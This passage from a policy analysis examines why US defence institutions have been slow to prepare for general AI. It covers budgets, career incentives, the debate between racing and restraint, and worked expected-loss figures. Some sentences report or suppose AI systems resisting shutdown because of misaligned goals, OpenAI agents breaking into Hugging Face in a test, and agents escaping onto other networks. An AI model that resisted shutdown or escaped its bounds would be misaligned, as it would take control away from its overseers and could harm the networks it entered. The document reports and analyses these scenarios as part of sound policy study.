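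The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 fits this pattern. According to The Cipher Brief, the agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that it aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. They also warned that AI had influenced targeting in recent wars. In these passages, AI is a tool states use against one another.

In his 2025 talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now campaigns for AGI preparation, argued that Washington understands the race against China but that the race towards superintelligence is "alien to our strategic thinking". His own memories show a strong habit of viewing AI as part of the race against China. He recalled watching Xi Jinping's New Year address from the Pentagon in 2018 and noticing a popular book on machine learning on the shelf behind Xi. Beall and his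 colleagues saw the book as a clear sign of what was at stake.

Armed forces sometimes take great care over dangers that involve no enemy. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed several times during the Cold War, and weapon designers must now ensure that if the explosive in a warhead goes off at one point by accident, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT is below one in a million. The government owned the bombs and would have been responsible for the explosion. Frontier models belong to companies, so although the Pentagon can set safety conditions for the AI it buys, as the June 2026 memorandum does, it has no similar responsibility for a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

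### The demands of current wars

Commanders tell Washington what they need, and a commander whose ships are under missile fire in the Red Sea will ask for interceptors. Requests from the American command in the Pacific helped shape Replicator. When Hicks gave Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, several options for a second round, he immediately chose defence against small drones. He had commanded troops in Iraq when roadside bombs were killing them, and he saw the drones as a similar danger.

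Members of Congress apply the same pressure. Representative Mike Gallagher warned the Pentagon not to pay for Replicator, a programme to deliver drones within two years, by taking money from long-range anti-ship missiles. If officials have to justify funding Replicator over more urgent needs, they would find it harder to justify funding research on superintelligence.

Yet the services have also neglected a war they were fighting. In 2007 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, proposed a crash programme to buy thousands of armoured vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. He later recalled that not one senior official, civilian or military, had supported him. Casualty rates in the new vehicles were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. Gates also struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that Predator drones, which troops in Iraq and Afghanistan badly wanted, belonged in the service's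 future. He complained of "next-war-itis", a preference for equipment suited to a later, larger conflict. The services were willing to plan for the future in this case, but they planned for one that would need the ships, aircraft and vehicles they already wanted.

### Postings, promotions and rival services

American officers typically change jobs every two or three years, and their superiors assess what they achieved in each. An officer who starts preparing for AGI will probably have moved on before anyone can tell whether the work was useful. Political appointees also have little time. Hicks regarded the fiscal 2025 budget plan, drawn up in 2023, as the Biden administration's last major chance to invest in autonomy across the department. She and Sherman add that backing something that fails can damage a career in any bureaucracy. Most of the evidence here is such testimony, because nobody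 can count the projects that ambitious officers chose not to propose.

Scholars of military innovation disagree about who can change these incentives. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argued that peacetime innovation depends on senior officers who create a path to promotion for junior officers who practise a new way of fighting, as the US Navy did for its aviators before the Second World War. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen gave more credit to civilian leaders who intervene when they fear defeat.

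Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary who sits on RAND's board, thinks civilians have to work with officers who want change, because an admiral cannot take money from the Navy and give it to the Army. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said civilian leaders, who recommend candidates for the top two ranks, should use those appointments to reward officers who understand AI.

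Danzig also blames the way the armed forces divide up their work. The Army handles land warfare and the Navy handles naval warfare, but no service has cyber warfare as its main concern, so cyber does badly in budgets and promotions. AGI would fit even less neatly into this division. Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's memorandum on AI, said in the same interview that agencies have traditionally bought a separate system for each task. A general-purpose model that needs a lot of computing power requires offices to pool their resources, and no office has a strong reason to go first.

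Even an established service can resist a technology that threatens its usual work. The Navy spent years developing a drone for surveillance and strikes from aircraft carriers, then turned it into the MQ-25, which refuels other aircraft. Hicks and Sherman quote two analysts who saw this as proof that bureaucracies resist innovations that threaten the status quo. But Hicks and Sherman, who watched some of the decisions from inside, allow that the change may have been wise.

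The government can lengthen postings when it thinks the work requires it. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than 30 years, and its directors now serve eight-year terms.

### Too few people who can check the claims

When an AI company predicts AGI within two years, an official without technical staff has trouble telling whether it is a careful forecast or a sales pitch, but she can try out a chatbot right away. Danzig said there was "way too little real expertise on AI at senior levels", and many of the practitioners surveyed made the same complaint.

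Officials with little expertise tend to rely on what they know. Collins told Danzig that people across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would agree with him that AI was going to be a very big deal, then describe a single well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 percent over the next 18 months. An office can check that claim because its staff know how long the process takes now, but they have no similar way to check a claim about a machine that could do the whole office's work.

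The Pentagon has cut one of its main sources of independent judgment. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* describes a memo reducing the operational testing office, which oversees realistic trials of new weapons, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), senators who oppose the cuts and call them "reckless" cite a Government Accountability Office audit, which found that the reorganisation had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests.

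More expertise would not necessarily make officials more interested in AGI. The JASON scientists who advised the Pentagon in 2017 were experts with no product to sell, and they recommended only a modest amount of AGI research.

### Technologies that disappointed

Officers who have heard many promises of revolutionary technology have reason to discount the next one. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade pursuing machine intelligence. Its planned products included a self-driving vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. The researchers made useful advances in computing but fell far short of the general machine intelligence they had hoped for.

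Danzig worries about the opposite reaction, in which officials put off useful work because they expect something better. In the 1990s he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, but members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning biologist, told them that such a vaccine was a fantasy. Danzig hears a similar argument from officials who excuse slow work on cyber defence by saying that AGI will change everything.

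The US government sometimes keeps pursuing a military technology despite past failure. In 1983 President Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Nobody has built one, yet missile defence is still among the largest items in the defence budget, and President Trump has revived the ambition in his Golden Dome project. Missile defence has advantages that AGI preparation lacks, including that analysts can count enemy missiles and that companies have interceptors to sell.

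### Long-range planning that does happen

Some defence planning extends much further than any AGI forecast. The Navy expects its Columbia-class submarines, now under construction, to serve into the 2080s. The Air Force plans to fly the B-52, which it received between 1955 and 1962, into the 2050s. American officers have kept detailed plans for nuclear war since 1960, although no war between nuclear-armed opponents has tested them. The armed forces therefore do prepare for events without precedent.

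DARPA is the best counterexample to the explanations based on budgets and careers. President Eisenhower created its forerunner in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to keep the United States from being surprised by new technology. DARPA's managers can fund research without waiting for a military service to confirm a need for it. Most of them stay three to five years, yet the agency has supported work that took decades to produce major benefits, including the network that grew into the internet. Short postings seem to do less harm in an organisation that exists to take risks and continues after its managers leave.

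The Office of Net Assessment did long-range thinking with far fewer people. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year. Its founding director, Andrew Marshall, ran it from 1973 to 2015 and sent its studies straight to the Pentagon's leaders so that other offices could not weaken them. CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an article by a defence analyst sympathetic to the office, credits its staff with seeing China as a future military rival in the 1990s, when few others in Washington did.

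Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment to close on 13 March 2025. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reported that he reassigned all its staff and cancelled related contracts. He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office, which was due within 30 days according to The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025). The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted in Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025), said the change would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges".

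*Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argued that closing the office would shift the Pentagon's attention to short-term priorities. The spokesman's wording supports that reading, but Hegseth did not reject long-range analysis outright, because he asked for a successor office. His instruction that the new office be consistent with his own priorities is more telling, since Marshall's office had been useful largely because it could tell a secretary that his priorities were wrong.

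These efforts differ in ways that help to show why preparation for AGI has been harder to establish.

| Long-range effort | Rival or danger | What it produces | Who looks after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia-class submarines | Nuclear-armed states | A fixed number of submarines | The Navy |
| DARPA | Technological surprise, often with no named rival | Research and prototypes | A permanent agency |
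| Office of Net Assessment, to March 2025 | The Soviet Union, later China | Studies | The defence secretary |
| Preparation for loss of control of AI | No enemy | Nothing agreed | A temporary steering committee |

The three established efforts each had an owner that expected to be there for years and was willing to defend them. A named rival also helps, as does a defined product that makes a budget easier to defend, but DARPA has often managed without a rival and Marshall's Office of Net Assessment produced only studies. Losing the owner's support can end an effort, as when a new secretary closed Marshall's office with a single memo. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they fit what Hicks and Sherman found with Replicator, which needed constant attention from senior leaders to keep other offices from changing its aims.

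AGI also fits poorly into the Pentagon's planning timescales. Danzig thinks the Pentagon swings between today's emergencies and technologies it expects in the distant future, while AI requires decisions "month-to-month or year-to-year". A submarine planned for 2060 will still be a submarine, so the Navy can settle most of its design early, but someone preparing for AGI in 2032 would need to revise the plan every few months.

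Congress's AI Futures Steering Committee is poorly placed to do that, because its mandate ends in December 2027. If it recommends the testing team that our official wants, the money will probably not arrive until October 2028, nine months after the committee ends.

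## The dispute over whether to prepare for general AI now

Budget rules, short postings and rivalry between the services help explain why the Pentagon would struggle to fund a team to test future AI. Analysts disagree about whether it should want one, sometimes even when they agree about how soon AGI will come.

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, defines AGI as human-level intelligence.

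| Camp | What it expects | What it wants from government | The risk if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | AGI soon, with a lasting advantage for the country that gets it first | Build data centres at top speed, hoard chips and hinder Chinese development | China pulls ahead in industry and other technology while America spends on AGI |
| Marathoners | Uneven improvement, one sector at a time | Spread the use of existing models, control costs and extend the power grid | A late start if AGI does come soon |
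| Skeptics | AGI decades away, if ever, and perhaps an investment bubble now | Buy ships and long-range weapons, and AI only where it clearly pays | America falls behind in a decisive technology |

Webster thinks most experts in both the United States and China are marathoners. He sides with them for now, because a government that starts at a steady pace can speed up later. Sprinting would be expensive, and he suggests it could mean scrapping the next generation of fighter aircraft or attack submarines.

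His scheme is useful but has no place for people who expect AGI soon and want to slow down. It also counts the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as skeptics. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, however, they say they expect AI to bring gradual economic growth, much as earlier inventions did, which is close to what a marathoner expects.

### The case for adoption first

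A July 2025 commentary in The Center Square praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan. It argued that AI companies' talk of imminent upheaval frightens people into using their products, which brings the companies more data and revenue. It also argued that the country lacks careful plans for deploying the AI it already has.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also worked on the West Point study of trust in AI, made a fuller argument in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay. They describe AGI as AI that can match or exceed human cognition, including the ability to learn new things. Researchers cannot agree on a more exact definition, so a race to AGI has no agreed finish line. Horowitz and Kahn instead expect a long series of improvements, and think that how much each country benefits will depend on how well it uses them.

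Those who favor focusing on the use of existing AI take their evidence from older technologies. Benjamin Franklin showed that lightning was electricity in 1752, and Alessandro Volta made a battery in 1799, but most homes did not have power outlets until well into the twentieth century. No country or company monopolized the benefits. A German engineer, Nicolaus Otto, built a modern combustion engine in 1876, yet the most prominent early car maker was Ford, an American company whose advantage was in production. If AI develops in the same way, the United States could build the best models in the world and still lose to a country that uses ordinary models better.

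Horowitz and Kahn therefore want the government to train its staff, including about the dangers of trusting machines too much, and to spend billions of dollars on modern computing and data systems, especially at the Pentagon. They object to pursuing AGI at the expense of adoption, but not to officials thinking about it.

One reply is that AGI, unlike electricity, could help with its own adoption. Many government AI projects stall because of old software and messy data, and a model equal to a million good programmers could fix much of that. Officials would still have to approve the results, so AGI might shorten the delay without removing it.

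A stronger reply is that some dangers do not depend on adoption. A criminal who uses a model to write malware needs only his own access to it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when no customer was using them. A slow bureaucracy would delay the benefits of AI to the government, and probably the government's defences, without delaying either danger.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) goes further and rejects AGI as a planning concern. Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. He defines AGI strictly, as a single system that exceeds people in every area of thought. But his argument is mainly about what armed forces do.

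Officers often describe a military decision as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Sensors can already do much of the observing, and automated weapons can do some of the acting. AI adds prediction, using statistics to fill in missing information. Lindsay argues that the whole loop is still guided by judgment, which depends on goals, values and commitments that a computer does not have. A model has nothing at stake in a war whose outcome people are willing to kill and die over. He therefore expects military use of AI to make armed forces more complicated and more dependent on people.

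He also thinks some companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate. AI companies can use the prospect of AGI to attract investment and win rules that hurt smaller competitors, while defence contractors can use the prospect of a Chinese victory to sell weapons. He worries more about leaders starting wars because they overrate their AI, officers losing the ability to read and think critically, and a financial crisis if investors lose faith in AI.

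Lindsay's account of judgment gives good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace a general staff, but less reason to dismiss accidents and misuse, since a system can do damage without caring about anything. His point about motives does not show that the forecasts are wrong, because a company can profit from an accurate one. "About zero" is also a very confident estimate for a question on which experienced forecasters differ by decades.

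### Adoption as a form of preparation

Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, also wants the Pentagon to concentrate on current AI, but he thinks this is the best way to prepare for what comes later. In his ChinaTalk interview he said he was sceptical of the concept of AGI because AI is "spiky", meaning it improves quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He does not expect a single day on which AGI arrives and changes everything.

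Danzig's main example is cyber conflict. The first country to use AI to find software flaws can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, and perhaps plant hidden weaknesses in its enemies' systems. He calls this advantage significant but perishable, because the other side will soon have similar tools. A defence ministry that waits for AGI will lose the chance. He compares such waiting to the belief early in the nuclear age that countries with atomic bombs no longer needed strong conventional forces. Those countries found that they still needed conventional forces for smaller conflicts.

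Teddy Collins, the former Biden White House official who co-hosted the interview, asked Danzig about the trade-off between automating routine tasks this year and preparing for something much stranger, given that the Pentagon has a limited number of people who can work on AI. Danzig answered that the best preparation for an unpredictable future is expertise, good relations with AI companies and practice at adopting new tools.

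Collins was not fully persuaded, because in his experience officials who thought too small were more common than officials who were waiting for AGI. Danzig agreed that this was a problem and gave an example from his years as a lawyer. When IBM introduced the personal computer, his firm thought it would be great for word processing.

The example seems to support Collins. The firm's lawyers were ready to adopt the computer, but that did not help them see what it would change. Similarly, a million Pentagon staff who draft reports with a chatbot will learn a lot about chatbots but very little about how to stop an agent that has escaped onto other networks. Danzig's approach would still give the government some of what it needs in that emergency, such as secure computing and people who know whom to call at the company. But the government probably also has to do some work that today's users do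 not need.

### Five problems and the case for a hedge

The RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd think government should do some of that work now. Mitre presented their list of five problems to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. He described AGI as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of mental tasks.

AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon" that decides a conflict. Mitre's example is a cyberattack that also disables the victim's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack. The first country to have such a weapon would be tempted to use it before its rivals caught up.

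In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent. The attacker would have to disable the opponent's nuclear forces with a plan never tested in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect important computers from networks.

**Shifts in power.** AGI might also change the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopted it. For example, it could make submarines easier to find, or make many cheap weapons more useful than a few precise ones. Mitre largely agrees with the adoption-first camp on this point. He told the senators that adopting a technology has tended to matter more than inventing it, citing a 2010 book by Horowitz.

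AGI could help non-experts make dangerous weapons by acting as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building one, but notes that AI agents may do some of the practical tasks. Fearon considers the spread of weapons of mass destruction to small groups a greater threat than war between major powers.

An AI system with enough autonomy might act independently in world affairs. If its goals differed from those its designers intended, it could cause harm that no one ordered. In the extreme case, it would resist being turned off because it could not pursue its goals while off.

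Countries might fight over AGI before anyone has it. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. Even if Fearon is right that no AI can disarm a nuclear power, a president who thinks otherwise may order an attack on a rival's data centres.

Mitre has also warned that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a secret programme to build a wonder weapon first would alarm rivals, and wide access to powerful models would speed up adoption but also help non-experts.

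In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd treat AGI as a technically credible possibility, though they do not claim to know when it will arrive. They argue that a government that dismisses this possibility risks having no ideas ready when AGI comes. Chorev and Predd add that leaders should be ready to change their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's progress, because measures that look unnecessary today may look obvious in hindsight.

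Mitre recommended a fairly modest hedge. He wants officials to understand the current technology, experiment with it in secure facilities, and write plans for events such as loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. Horowitz and Danzig could support the first two recommendations without changing their minds about AGI, since only the plans require officials to take seriously something that may never happen.

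The hedging argument is incomplete because it doesn't establish how much to spend. Pandemics and solar storms are credible possibilities too, and a department cannot prepare fully for all of them. "Credible" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 60 percent chance. A few people writing plans would be worth paying for in either case, but a building full of engineers and computers might not be.

### Why urgency leads some people to race and others to slow down

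Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing to build AGI in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible. Lindsay quotes his prediction that AGI would provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build it before China, guard its laboratories against spies, and use some of its lead to make the technology safe.

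The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, drew up a plan to act on this kind of urgency. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, written shortly before he took office in January 2025, proposed several simultaneous "moonshots" modelled on the Manhattan Project. A general would run one of them, a large AI computing cluster on a military base near Washington. A steering committee would report directly to the president for six months, and the National Security Council would prepare options to destroy, disrupt or delay hostile AGI systems.

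SCSP argued that several programmes were affordable because AGI, unlike the space race, does not depend only on hardware. It also pointed to areas where China was stronger, such as electricity generation, which matters for data centres. China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, although American private investment in AI was nearly nine times China's in 2023.

Two months later Schmidt reached a very different conclusion about moonshots. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. According to the summary in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), they argued that a country that openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotage, perhaps including attacks on its data centres.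 They called this deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They still wanted the United States to compete in AI, for example by making more of its own chips, but they thought a rush for supremacy would make the country less safe.

Wang had also sounded different in January, when he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Transformer argues that AI companies promoted the idea of a race because it served their interests. Within about eight months, Schmidt or an organisation he founded had supported a crash programme, warned that a bid for supremacy would invite attack, and argued against obsessing over AGI. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* attributes the last argument to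 a New York Times article Schmidt co-wrote that August. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo does not carry his name, so he may never have agreed with all of it.

Others draw a stronger conclusion from the same premise. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks and has long campaigned for more caution, wrote in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that human-level AI across a broad range of abilities is likely if present trends continue. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in Common Dreams, called an AGI race "a suicide race". A country gains little by getting the technology first if nobody can control it.

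The dispute between racing and restraint therefore depends less on when general AI will arrive than on whether the winner can keep its lead and control what it has built. People who think both are possible have good reason to race, while those who doubt that humans could control superintelligence have reason to slow every side down, including their own.

A country can still end up racing when restraint would serve it better. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. The incentives to compete grow stronger when the model includes wonder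 weapons and pre-emptive strikes. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and real governments can sometimes change the payoffs through treaties, inspections or threats.

Experts also disagree about how fast to develop AGI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when each country is guessing what the others can do, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies there that fast competition makes developers cut corners on safety and security. The editors point out that competitive pressure may also make countries less open, so the race could speed up without the openness that Kreps's argument depends on.

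Restraint would be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for missiles, but a bank and an army can use the same AI model. To tell civilian from military use, inspectors would need access to commercial and military secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest in that volume that leading countries and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, perhaps through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep government contracts. The plan would do little about an uncontrolled civilian model, which many advocates of restraint fear more than military AI.

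Some people want both a lead in AI and a slowdown. Anthropic has called the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible if a country with a comfortable lead uses part of it for safety, as Aschenbrenner proposed, but that country would have to trust its estimate of how far ahead it is. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" when a reporter asked him about slowing down.

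Mark Beall distinguishes the race with China from the race towards superintelligence, and this distinction offers another way to combine the two positions. A government could compete hard to use AI it understands and hold back from systems it does not understand. Separating the two will be difficult because the companies that supply the first kind of AI are trying to build the second.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive another country's AGI breakthrough, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The United States would do this by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic argument for a similar policy. He expects frequent accidents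 as organisations connect AI agents to complicated systems in which one failure quickly causes another, so a country that limits the damage could gain more from AI over time than the country that reached AGI first. Such measures would also be useful against today's AI, which makes them easier to justify to someone who doubts that AGI is coming.

### Which arguments have held up since 2025

Many of these arguments date from 2025, and some of the claims behind them are now out of date. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Horowitz and Kahn judged it a normal advance and wrote that the best language models still had many of the problems models had in 2022, including shallow reasoning, poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning.

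The suggestion that capability was stalling now looks wrong, at least for software and cyber work. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and in September OpenAI gave Astra its Critical cyber rating. "Shallow reasoning" is a poor description of such systems. The criticism that models cannot keep learning on the job may still be fair, because these results do not test that ability.

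Horowitz and Kahn could reply that they predicted this steady progress. But they also expected the competition to last a generation, and AI now changes a great deal within a single budget cycle, whether or not anyone calls the result AGI.

The longer forecasts cannot be judged yet. Lindsay's prediction about 2027 has more than a year to run, and strong results in software do not refute his argument about judgment in war. On the other side, SCSP expected "the next level of AGI" in 2025 but did not say which level it meant, so nobody can check its prediction. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that the latest prediction for AGI was one to three years, so that prediction runs until September 2027.

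A year after publishing the call to stop obsessing over AGI, CNAS published another commentary, *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan. The warning shot was the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A person can take the escape seriously and still dislike the term AGI, so the two pieces do not strictly contradict each other.

Claims about slow adoption have held up better. Horowitz and Kahn cited estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilot projects never reach full use, though such figures depend heavily on what counts as failure. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies that already use AI. Even among these companies, just under a quarter were using AI agents at least moderately, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Adoption also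 faces physical limits. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* reports that New York state has imposed a year-long moratorium on very large new data centres.

Chatbots are an exception, having spread much faster than electricity did. More than a million Pentagon staff started using them within about six months. But much of this use seems to be for paperwork, so the way the Pentagon fights has changed more slowly.

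Fast AI progress and slow government adoption give both sides an argument. The adoption-first camp can point to the growing capabilities that the government isn't using. Those who want preparation can point out that criminals, rival states and the AI companies themselves may use those capabilities first.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how forecasts and the quality of preparation combine. The numbers are invented and stand for losses in any unit a government cares about.

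Suppose a government can either adopt near-term AI alone or also prepare for transformative AI. With adoption alone, it loses 100 if transformative AI arrives and nothing otherwise. If it also prepares, it loses 40 if transformative AI arrives and 10 otherwise, because it spent money and staff on preparation it never needed.

Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives. The expected loss from adoption alone is 100*p*. The expected loss with preparation is 40*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 30*p*. Preparation is better when 100*p* > 10 + 30*p*, or when *p* is above 1/7 (about 14 percent).

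If the preparation is poor and reduces the loss only from 100 to 90, the expected loss with preparation is 10 + 80*p*, so preparing is worthwhile only when *p* is above 50 percent.

| Probability of transformative AI | Adoption alone | With good preparation | With poor preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 11.5 | 14 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 26 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 80 | 34 | 74 |

Two officials who put the chance at 20 percent could therefore disagree about whether to prepare even if both reasoned correctly. One might think that a testing team and a response plan would prevent most of the damage, while the other might think the team and plan would be out of date or ignored when the crisis came.

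In general, preparation is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that transformative AI arrives, is greater than *c*/(*c* + *r*), where *c* is the cost wasted if it does not arrive and *r* is the amount by which preparation reduces the loss if it does. Most positions in this dispute can be expressed as claims about these three quantities.

- Lindsay thinks *p* is close to zero for AGI, and on that view expensive preparation for it is hard to justify.
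- Danzig thinks that adoption itself reduces the danger. If it cut the loss from 100 to 60, preparation would reduce it by only another 20, and the threshold would rise from 14 percent to 33 percent.
- Jackson's resilience measures are useful anyway, so *c* is small. If it were 2 instead of 10, with *r* still at 60, the threshold would fall to about 3 percent.
- Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a bid for supremacy would provoke attacks. If so, *r* could be negative for a crash programme, and no value of *p* would justify it.

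The organisers of the Ottawa workshop argued that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would justify preparing. With *r* at 60, that is true only if the wasted cost is below about 3. They may well be right that such a chance justifies a small planning staff, but by the same calculation, it would not justify a programme on the scale of a new submarine.

The example leaves out, among other things, that governments can prepare a little at first and more later, as Webster recommends, and that the worst outcomes may be too severe to measure on the same scale as a budget. It also treats *r* as known, although there is hardly any evidence about it beyond what players in RAND's exercises wished they had.

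## How long-term risk arguments have entered US law and government

An official who decides that preparation is worthwhile still has to get it into a law, an order or a budget. An argument about long-term AI risk usually goes through five steps. First, someone makes the argument. Someone then restates it in terms of a threat that the government already recognises, such as a cyberattack. A legislator or official puts it into a bill, an order or a memorandum. An office takes charge of the work, with staff and money. Finally, the office produces a result, such as a test, a rule or a public report. An argument can fail at any step, and officials can do something quite different from what its proponents wanted.

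### The October 2024 memorandum

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI that called for a separate memorandum on national security. He signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024.

The memorandum turned the general warning into specific tests. It gave the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The last two are close to the concerns of people who worry about losing control of AI. Much of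 the memorandum dealt with other matters, such as protecting American developers from spies and getting AI into use at security agencies, so the emphasis on adoption did not begin with President Trump.

The institute published results on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model by December 2024, well before the deadline. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, now labels it defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In a December 2025 White House order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump called Biden's approach an "attempt to paralyze this industry". But he did not rescind the national security memorandum until June 2026, when he issued his own.

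Some of its contents survive elsewhere. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center, which Biden had made responsible for classified cyber tests, is protected from a change of president because Congress had written it into law. Congress also gave the centre a new task in the 2025 defence act, which Lawfare describes as developing guidance to protect advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

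Voluntary testing before release also returned in a narrower form. Trump's executive order of June 2026 was mainly about cyber defence, and the White House summary lists protecting military and civilian government networks among the order's priorities. According to w.media's *Trump's Executive Order frames U.S. AI policy around deregulation*, agencies will write a classified benchmark of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may submit those models for government review. A model that was poor at hacking but good at automating AI research could therefore fall outside the scheme, although Biden's testers would have had reason to examine it.

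### The AI Safety Institute and its new name

Unlike most of these efforts, the AI Safety Institute had a permanent staff. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and technical standards for industry. Safety researchers had long argued that someone independent of the developers should check models for dangerous abilities before release. One of those researchers, Paul Christiano, known for warning that AI systems might one day take control from people, became the institute's head of AI safety. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models.

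In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had imposed censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", but he kept national security as the centre's purpose. His department told the staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for hidden flaws and foreign influence. That autumn the staff published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they found less capable and less secure than American ones.

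The staff continued testing models and kept their agreements with American developers, so someone who mainly wanted the government to be able to examine frontier models could call the conversion a success. People who can test whether a model will attack networks for a criminal can also learn to test whether it will do so unprompted. But the department no longer listed loss of control among its examples, and the word "demonstrable" makes it hard to restore, because nobody can demonstrate a danger from a system that does not exist yet.

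### The Senate hearing of March 2025

Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing on AI, called for the Pentagon to adopt AI faster before Jim Mitre of RAND warned the subcommittee about AGI. According to the transcript, *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025), Rounds said in his opening statement that the department "must rapidly harness" advances in AI. He had just come from a closed session with Cyber Command, DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office. The Washington Times (2025) put his words near the end of its article, after Mitre's warning, which can make them look like a reply. His remark is good evidence of what he wanted from the hearing, but it was not his answer to the warning.

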